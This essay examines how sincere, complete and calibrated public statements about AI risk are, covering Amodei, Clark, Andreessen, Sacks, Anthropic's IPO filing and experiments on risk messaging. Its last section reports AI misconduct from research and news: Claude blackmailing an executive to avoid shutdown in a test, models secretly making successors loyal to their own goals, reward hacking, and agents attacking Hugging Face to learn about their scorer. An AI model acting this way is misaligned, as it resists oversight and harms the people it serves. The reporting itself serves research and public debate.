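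LeCun's case for the word "deluded" depends partly on his view, as summarised by The Decoder, that language models are incapable of complex planning. The attack on Hugging Face, in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, makes that view much harder to maintain than when he wrote the post.

### Saying less than one believes

Other critics think Amodei's warnings are sincere but his proposals are far too weak for the dangers he describes. Shakeel Hashim argued this in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published soon after *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei had written that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, and that governments should start with transparency laws and add stronger ones if the evidence called for them. Hashim replied that California didn't pass its transparency law, SB 53, until September 2025, nearly three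 years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

That took 34 months. If a stronger law took as long from the date of Amodei's essay, it would arrive in November 2028, 10 to 22 months after the AI it was supposed to govern. Amodei did say that powerful AI might be considerably further off, in which case his sequence could work. But he also thinks the danger may well come early, so a plan that depends on it coming late doesn't suit his own view.

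Hashim also points out that Amodei worries about authoritarian countries having large data centres, while his company accepts investment from non-democratic ones. Amodei thinks the governance of AI companies will become crucial, yet Anthropic was reportedly planning a stock market listing, which Hashim expects to weaken its governance. Hashim says the company has also watered down bills. Not all of these choices are necessary for staying in the race, as building AI is, so they need a separate defence.

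His most important point about honesty is that Amodei gives conflicting reasons for starting with transparency. Sometimes Amodei argues that it is wise because nobody knows enough to write stricter rules, and at other times he suggests that it is all politicians will accept. The first reason implies that he wouldn't want stricter rules yet even if he could have them, while the second implies that he would, so a legislator can't tell whether he recommends stricter rules now.

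Amodei has since answered part of this by asking for binding laws and a slower industry. In January he had written that "much more significant action" might become necessary if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger. The attack on Hugging Face provided some of that evidence, so his change of position is consistent with what he wrote, but this doesn't settle which reason he had for holding back before.

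Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people who fear AI hold back far too much. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges them to say what they believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argues that listeners who see a speaker embarrassed to mention extinction learn that it is an embarrassing thing to believe, and that they listen more seriously when the speaker treats it as a serious and sensible concern. He also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that it would be received badly.

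This is good advice about sincerity, but it can conflict with calibration. Soares wants people to present the danger as obvious, but many well-informed people don't find it obvious. A speaker can say without shame, "I think this could kill everyone, and here is why others disagree." If he leaves out the disagreement to sound more confident, he is still sincere about his belief but misleads the audience about the evidence.

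Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, went further in an October 2023 post called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had met many people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but, thinking this infeasible, publicly argued for milder measures so they would be taken seriously. Although these people avoided outright falsehoods, Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others has the same result as stating a falsehood.

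That definition is too broad if it covers every compromise. A councillor who would like a speed limit of 20 but campaigns for 30, because 30 can pass, isn't deceiving anybody unless she tells people that 30 is safe without believing it. Similarly, an AI policy advocate who thinks only a halt would prevent disaster can support a transparency law as a first step, but shouldn't imply that the law is enough.

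By that test, Leahy and Alfour have a good case against people who want a halt but present themselves as moderates. The case is harder to make against Amodei, who writes openly that stopping is undesirable and that people can overcome the risks. He may be wrong, but there is no public evidence that he believes otherwise. Leahy and Alfour's argument also applies to the executives who told Axios privately that they feared mass unemployment, since hiding that fear makes their industry look harmless.

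### Three passages compared

The table applies the four tests to a passage from Andreessen's manifesto, one from Clark's speech at The Curve, and one from the introduction to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Passage | Sincerity | Completeness | Calibration | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, October 2023: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and such deaths are "a form of murder" | No sign that he doubts it | Poor: counts only the deaths that delay would cause | Poor: allows no exceptions | Good on policy, poor on "murder" |
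| Clark, October 2025: an AI that helps to design its successor "will surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed | No sign that he doubts it | Fair: says that it doesn't do this today | Poor: "surely" goes beyond the evidence | Open to dispute |
| Amodei, January 2026: "some or all of the risks discussed here may not materialize" | No sign that he doubts it | Good, but without a figure for the risk | Good, but hedged too broadly | Open to dispute |

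The column on sincerity is nearly useless, because a text can't show whether its writer believes it. The best evidence is what people said when they had less to gain. In 2016, years before Anthropic existed, Amodei watched the boat set itself on fire for points and told Clark, "It explains the safety problem." Clark recalls that he loved the boat too. Andreessen has been just as consistent, and his firm brought back its conversation about the manifesto in 2026.

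Amodei does best on completeness. Near the quoted passage he writes that government action can "destroy economic value", and that there is some chance that sceptics of the risks are right. But he says only that "our odds are good", which could mean 60% or 99%. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it removes 4 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. In the earlier example about people now alive, a year's delay had to remove 0.38 points to be worthwhile, so Amodei's phrase doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

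Andreessen's "any" is easy to refute. If a developer waits a week to fix a medical system that recommends fatal doses, the wait saves lives. Clark's next few sentences don't support his "surely". He asks whether he can rule out that an AI will want a say in its own design, and answers no, but people can't rule out many things they consider unlikely. He also said he was "sure it is coming to life", although he explained in his preamble that his fears and policy ideas don't depend on whether the system is conscious.

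Amodei makes the opposite mistake. He writes, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," but in the same essay he gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years and says that misalignment has "a measurable probability". These estimates of likelihood are among the most useful statements in the essay, and a disclaimer that covers them protects the writer more than it informs the reader.

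Andreessen invests in AI companies and campaigns against rules that would slow them, which is consistent with his argument. His conduct is harder to square with the word "murder". His firm also invests in cryptocurrency, and by the manifesto's standard, money that goes there instead of to life-saving AI lets people die. If he doesn't mean the word literally, he is exaggerating a threat, which is what opponents of AI panic complain about. Whether Clark and Amodei act consistently with their views depends on whether a careful company really makes its rivals safer, and a reader can't settle that from the passages.

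Amodei's passage is more honest than Andreessen's mainly because he says how he could be wrong. Clark also names a danger, but he is about as overconfident as Andreessen. So a speaker who names the downsides avoids one kind of dishonesty, leaving out something the public needs to know, but can still mislead people about how likely the harm is.

Three short passages can't rank the two camps, and choosing other passages would have changed the results. Andreessen would have scored better on completeness if the passage had come from his June 2023 essay for a16z, where he conceded that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", often the same technologies that did enormous good. Clark's request for data on jobs, mental health and child safety would have scored better on calibration, because he predicts nothing in it and only wants the public to make companies share what they know.

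## The charge that warnings or reassurances serve the speaker

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* here means a firm shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. Sacks was reacting to Jack Clark's speech about his fear of AI, and he held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

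Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. Anthropic had supported California's transparency law, SB 53, which Amodei said exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and it had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups use Claude, so Anthropic would hurt its own customers by harming start-ups.

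The point about customers covers only start-ups that build on Claude, such as one making a legal assistant. A start-up that trains a model to replace Claude is a competitor, and Anthropic would gain if it failed. The exemption is the better answer because it directly addresses how capture would work.

### From a warning to a barrier

A leading company would first warn that its technology is dangerous. Lawmakers would respond with a rule, often on the company's advice. Complying would cost every developer roughly the same amount, which the leading company could easily afford but smaller rivals could not. Some of them would give up or never start, so the leading company would face less competition.

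Suppose a rule costs each developer $10 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that rate, it would pay about 0.03% of its annual revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would pay half of its revenue. If the rule applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would pay about 2%.

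SB 53 is poor evidence of capture because it works roughly like the version with a threshold. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers above the revenue line. A smaller company that trains a very large model still has to publish some information and report serious incidents, but few start-ups can afford to train on that scale.

Andreessen made a more general version of the accusation in his June 2023 essay, using a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from the bans because the legal shops were closed. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. In his view, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe in the danger, while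 the bootleggers are chief executives who want a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

The model explains how a law can pass for mixed reasons, but it can't show whether the law is good. The Baptists might have been right about drinking. The comparison is also imperfect, because a bootlegger profits from a ban he ignores, whereas Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asks for. It would gain only if those rules burdened its rivals more.

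The details of the rules are the best public evidence. Regulatory capture would be more likely if Anthropic wanted to remove exemptions for small companies, or if it supported duties it already met and opposed those that would change its own behaviour. Internal documents discussing how a rule would shut out competitors would be stronger evidence, but none are public.

Some of Amodei's later proposals seem to support Sacks's case better than SB 53 does. Amodei wants action against distillation, which is also a cheap way for rivals to catch up. The limited antitrust exemptions he proposes could let leading companies agree to hold back their products, which a cartel would also want. And a rule based on a model's capabilities could apply to a small company that trains a very strong model, whatever its revenue. All three proposals have a plausible safety purpose, but a legislator should ask who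 else would gain from them.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays claims that the company lobbied against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm occurs. The critics also say Clark was plainly wrong to claim New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. If they are right, he used small companies as a reason to weaken a bill aimed at large ones like his own.

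That would be self-interested, but it differs from Sacks's account, in which Anthropic wants expensive rules that only large companies can afford. It fits a kind of regulatory capture in which the industry gets rules too weak to change anything. Michael Hiltzik, the Los Angeles Times columnist, makes that complaint about the large AI companies, whose proposals he considers tantamount to self-regulation.

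Anthropic's framework for advanced AI also gives some evidence against that. In it, the company argues that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. A company that wanted weak rules would do better to ask for one weak federal law to replace all the state ones. But in the meantime a start-up may have to follow several different state laws, which was Sacks's complaint.

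### Warnings as advertising

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also claiming that the product is very powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to only about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) compared this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually little harm to itself, because the subject helped set it apart from its rivals.

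Not every warning makes a good advertisement, though. A bank might buy a model because its developer says it is alarmingly good at finding security flaws. It is harder to see why a hospital would buy one because the developer thinks AI could kill everyone. The warning about jobs probably comes closest to a sales pitch, because an employer who hears that AI could do half of all entry-level office work also learns that he might save on wages.

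Anthropic has also lost business over its public positions. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now lists its safety positions among its business risks.

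The refusal was about particular military uses, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders really fear extinction, but it is some evidence against the idea that they take only positions that help sales. It also suggests that if Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, it isn't succeeding, because capture depends on their goodwill.

### What the reassurers stand to gain

Sacks and Andreessen have financial interests of their own. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and those stakes would be worth less if regulation raised the start-ups' costs. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks, directly or through his firm, still had 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied having a conflict of interest.

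Huang sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them if they slowed down. But his interests partly overlap with Amodei's. Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Nvidia therefore gains if Anthropic prospers, even though Anthropic's chief executive is asking for a slowdown.

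Both camps also pay for election campaigns. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman back Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That gift is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it raised, and about as much as Anthropic took in every five hours in the first half of 2026.

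Both sides had wins in the March congressional primaries. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First Action backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won hers. Three races can't show how much the money mattered, especially since Bean had been in Congress before and Foushee already held her seat.

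Someone might fund Leading the Future because he sincerely believes that regulation will cause deaths, or only to protect his investments. Anthropic's donation could likewise reflect sincere belief or financial interest. A financial interest is a reason to look for better evidence that people mean what they say about AI, but it is not enough to dismiss them, because that would rule out almost everyone who builds AI or invests in it.

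### Cheap words and costly acts

Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it would be much less attractive to someone who was only pretending. Suppose that half of 100 AI companies sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and that 90% of the sincere companies and 60% of the insincere ones issue warnings. An outsider then hears warnings from 45 sincere companies and 30 insincere ones. The chance that a company which warns is sincere is 45/75, or 60%, which is only slightly higher than the 50% chance before it warned.

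Now suppose that 50% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would do something expensive about the danger, such as delaying a product. Then 25 sincere companies and five insincere ones would act, so a company that acts has a 25/30, or 83%, chance of being sincere. If it also warns, and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the chance rises to about 88%. A company that doesn't act has a 36% chance of being sincere, so not acting is evidence of insincerity, though far from proof.

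These numbers are invented, but the result depends most on how often an insincere company would also announce a delay. If delays were good publicity and cost little, 40% of insincere companies might announce one. A delay would then raise the chance that a company is sincere to only 56%.

All of this concerns what a company believes, not whether it is right. People who gave away their possessions because they expected the world to end on a particular date were clearly sincere, but they were wrong. Similarly, Anthropic could give up half its revenue out of fear of AI, and the fear would be no more likely to be justified.

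Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model looks fairly costly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's commitments to buy and lease computing power at more than $70 billion over 12 months. Six weeks' worth is about $8 billion. Anthropic can still use most of that computing power to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Losing time to competitors may hurt it more.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay, however. They learned of the planned November start from the same person who announced the delay. A company whose data or chips weren't ready could present an ordinary hold-up as a sacrifice. Amodei also said the delay was partly meant to improve protection against theft, which a purely commercial company would want too.

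*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article from June 2026, proposes a stricter standard. On 12 June the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which from outside looked much like a voluntary pause. The article suggests that a real voluntary pause applies to building the next model, starts before release, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. Anthropic's delay meets the first two tests but doesn't clearly meet the third, because Amodei will decide in January whether the company has done enough.

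Embedded evaluators could settle some of this by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision. The more than 100 engineers whom Anthropic is moving to safety and security work would also notice if the move were only for show. Anthropic also risks a securities fraud case if it misleads investors about something as important as its next model, because its shares now trade publicly.

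### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement says something false about an important matter or omits something important that it had to disclose. Directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. The prospectus is therefore an unusual chance to see how Anthropic describes the danger of AI when careless statements could cost it money.

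*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern. The company also tells investors that its models have got better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure, and that an accident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business.

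The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing means little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. An investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company hid, but will seldom have a case over one it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include a risk even if the company's leaders think it very unlikely.

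This limits what the prospectus can show about Sacks's accusation. He thinks Anthropic exaggerates the risks, but securities law mainly discourages companies from playing them down. The filing makes it harder for Anthropic to claim later that it didn't know about the danger. It also slightly weakens the view that the warnings were meant only for politicians, because the company repeated them to prospective investors.

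Zvi Mowshowitz reached almost the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The table compares the prospectus with what Anthropic and its leaders have said or done elsewhere. Its last row draws on Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which describes a draft that Reuters had seen.

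| Subject | Elsewhere | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance at 10–25%, in Nolan | AI "could pose" existential risks |
| Safety tests | Clark and Amodei warn that models can recognise them | This is "a significant limitation" on assessing safety |
| Self-improvement | Amodei wants a legal limit on its speed | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, on Mowshowitz's reading |
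| Slowing down | Anthropic delays its next model on its own | The whole industry has to do it, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Safety spending | About 6% of the computing power for AI research, in a sample week in July | The draft gave no figure |

The two accounts agree on testing. The prospectus is vaguer about extinction, because "could" fits both a 25% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. An investor would learn more from those statements than from "could".

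The self-improvement row is the most awkward for Amodei. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's business depends on the process that its chief executive wants the law to slow down. The two positions are consistent if slowing down alone isn't viable for any company, which is Amodei's reason for wanting a law. But they also mean that Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to carry on until Congress acts. The delay to its next model is more than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing, so in this case the company did more than it had promised investors.

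The risks didn't put many investors off. Anthropic (2026) sold 980 million shares, including those of its co-founders, at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), orders came to nearly seven times the supply, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17. But the price is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, or of whether investors believed the warnings. If everyone dies, it makes no difference to an investor whether he owned Anthropic shares, government bonds or nothing. A buyer can believe in a 20% chance of extinction and still buy, because only the other 80% affects which investment turns out best.

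Each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million of shares and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore cost each of them about $1.8 billion. Amodei wrote in January that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge makes personal greed a weaker motive, but it doesn't remove the pressure to keep the company ahead.

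Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, argues that even a sincere executive can't be trusted to regulate himself, which would apply to Amodei even if he means every word. Such an executive may honestly judge that a model is safe enough because he is tired, behind schedule and surrounded by people who agree with him.

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show who could overrule him. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. This is a real check that few companies have, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it was designed more for good corporate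 governance than for AI safety. The arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to move faster, but it does much less to protect the public if the founders are wrong about what is safe.

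## What talk of AI risk does to those who hear it

A warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it does good or harm. Critics say that talk of extinction frightens people needlessly and distracts them from the damage AI already does. In May 2026 Andreessen added that it teaches AI systems to misbehave. Cautious optimists hope that candour about the risks earns trust and gets people to act. A company that knows of a danger has a duty to disclose it whatever the effects, but the effects should influence how it does so, and researchers can test some of them.

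### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of a future AI doomsday is a distraction and urged people to stop it. It called such narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. In September 2026, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* repeated the argument, calling extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage.

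*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic varied. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how much they would matter.

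The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows what happened to those ratings. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

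| Rating of immediate harms | Study and participants | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 3,000 in the US | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 4,800 in the US | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact | Study 2, 3,000 in the US and UK | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Study 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
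| Their likelihood | Study 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Study 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the six changes is a fall. It is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments, but its adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass an unadjusted test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce the fall. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale looks unlikely.

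Reading five headlines in one sitting is not much like following years of news coverage, and the experiments don't show how long any effect lasts. Still, fear of extinction mostly didn't push out other worries, though critics had predicted it would. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Institutions may be easier to distract than individuals. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this version of the argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They point out that Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed someone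 in the office of Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

That shows influence, but the warnings diverted the money only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on present harms. Donors persuaded by reasoning like Bostrom's might well have funded work on preventing engineered pandemics instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in the claim that warnings distract by inflating hype and investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the warnings.

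Loi and colleagues also think companies like this kind of risk because it doesn't threaten their profits, which are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. That argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because Amodei has since asked for a legal waiting period that would slow Anthropic down too.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find that researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction support many of the same policies, but disagree about whether they are really competing for resources. A law on incident reports would serve both groups, since an AI system that breaks into a company is both a present harm and a warning of worse. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, however, would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language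 Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question, which seems right.

Speculation can also widen what people notice. In an experiment on medical AI, *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types (worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. Measured by Shannon entropy, the control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about five types. The equivalent number was about eight among people who read a story and 13 among those who also discussed one. The stories were about medicine, not extinction, so the experiment shows only that imagining future harms doesn't have to narrow people's attention.

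### Trust and the answered objection

Cautious optimists often assume that people will trust a speaker more if he admits the downsides. Communication researchers have studied a similar idea for decades. A *two-sided message* mentions the arguments against the speaker's position, and a *refutational* one also answers them. Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 each combined the results of many experiments that compared such messages with one-sided ones.

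They found that, on average, raising an objection and answering it persuaded people slightly better than ignoring it, while raising it without answering it tended to work slightly worse. O'Keefe also found that advertisements were a partial exception, because an ad that admitted a drawback without answering it gained credibility and was no less persuasive. People expect advertisements to be one-sided, so an admission probably surprises them.

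By this standard, Andreessen's June 2023 essay should persuade more people than his manifesto. The essay replies to five fears, whereas the manifesto mostly denounces the people who hold them. Amodei also answers objections when he pairs each risk with remedies. Clark talks much more about the creature in the dark than about how to control it, so his speech would probably be a poor way to win support for building AI. But if he aimed to alarm people, he needed instead to answer the objection that the danger is exaggerated.

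It is unclear how far these results apply to AI executives. An executive who warns about his own product is partly advertising and partly arguing about public policy, and these two kinds of message had different results in the experiments. His audience may also know that he is still building the product, which could make his warning seem braver or less sincere. The experiments measured persuasion, and if listeners can't tell a good answer about alignment from a bad one, a confident bad answer could win their trust just as well.

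In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how a narrower kind of candour, admitting that a figure is uncertain, affects trust. They used facts such as unemployment numbers and ran one experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only a little, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

That suggests Amodei would lose little by giving his range of 10–25% for a catastrophe instead of saying "our odds are good". The comparison is imperfect, because statisticians can calculate the range around an unemployment figure from a survey, whereas Amodei's range is a judgement. Putting numbers on that judgement could make it seem better founded than it is, but he could also explain how he arrived at them and what would change them.

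### Fear and support for rules

Many people were worried about AI well before the arguments of autumn 2026. Pew Research Center surveys in 2025 found that far more Americans felt mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited. Concern also outweighed excitement across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, but by a smaller margin. Gallup found in the same year that a large majority of Americans wanted to keep safety rules for AI even if that meant slower development. These surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't measure how people reacted to it.

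Andreessen dismisses negative polls about AI as products of loaded questions and a hostile press, according to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of a May podcast episode. He prefers to look at people's behavior, noting that they use AI more and more and keep paying for it. He also cites a poll in which AI ranked only 29th among the issues Americans care about, behind energy costs, crime and schools.

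He is right that a question's wording can change the answer, and that people may not think much about a worry they mention when asked. But using a technology doesn't show that people want it unregulated. Most adults drive, and few want to abolish driving tests. And if AI really ranked 29th in the spring of 2026, three years of public talk about extinction had not caused much panic, contrary to what some accelerationists say.

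Hoes and Gilardi provide the best measure here of how much a warning frightens people, and the effect they found is modest, at a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It's harder to say whether that fear leads people to support action. Their first two studies also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policy, but the published article concentrates on distraction. A speaker who describes a danger without saying what to do about it leaves others to propose a response, and a frightened public might then support embedded evaluators or, as Fist and Khan fear, a ban on data centres.

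How people talk about the risk could matter as much as whether they mention it. Six days after Amodei's September essay, Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that anxiety about AI is rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". Describing AI as a creature, as Clark does, may lead people to think it is more independent than it is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* considers this plausible, because such language makes a hypothetical mind easy to picture, but concludes that the particular effect of the language still needs testing.

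### Did stories about evil AI teach Claude to blackmail?

Warnings about AI also reach language models, which learn from internet text that includes a great deal of writing about AIs that lie, scheme and kill.

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and implied that he was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. In a May 2026 post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

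Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Musk added, "Maybe me too", as Thubron (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*. On a podcast released three days after Anthropic's post, Andreessen argued that the doomers had written the scenarios and that the model had trained on them and was now acting them out.

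Anthropic's technical account is more careful than its post. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main fault was a gap in the company's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and so hadn't taught Claude how to behave when it could act on its own with tools such as email. They think Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, "most likely" from science fiction. If so, films and novels would have influenced Claude more than policy essays did.

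They have some evidence for this. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained models on documents about Claude's principles together with stories about admirable AI characters, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the fact that this training helped doesn't show what caused the blackmail. A direct test of Andreessen's claim would vary only how much frightening text about AI a model is trained on.

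Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four small models, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models learned from about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions that each offered a good and a bad action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the goals its developers chose or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

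| What the model read about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row gives Andreessen some support, because the model trained on little text about AI behaved better. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, about 9% of the pretraining text in total. The result therefore can't show how much of the harm came from warnings and how much from fiction or ordinary news.

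The third row is a more direct test of bad examples, and the effect is small. With the extra documents, the model went from choosing the bad action slightly less than half the time to choosing it about half the time, as it would by chance. The documents made no difference on questions they didn't cover.

All four models then received the same further training to make them useful and safe. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Even the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if pretraining included many examples of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of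 the harm lasted.

These models are far less capable than Claude, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than running a company's email. The researchers could also train each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point rise in the third row could more easily be.

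Reading about evil AI also can't explain every kind of misbehaviour. The boat-racing program of 2016 was trained on no text, but it still drove in circles to score points. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. OpenAI's agents were doing something closer to this kind of cheating when they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the program that scored them.

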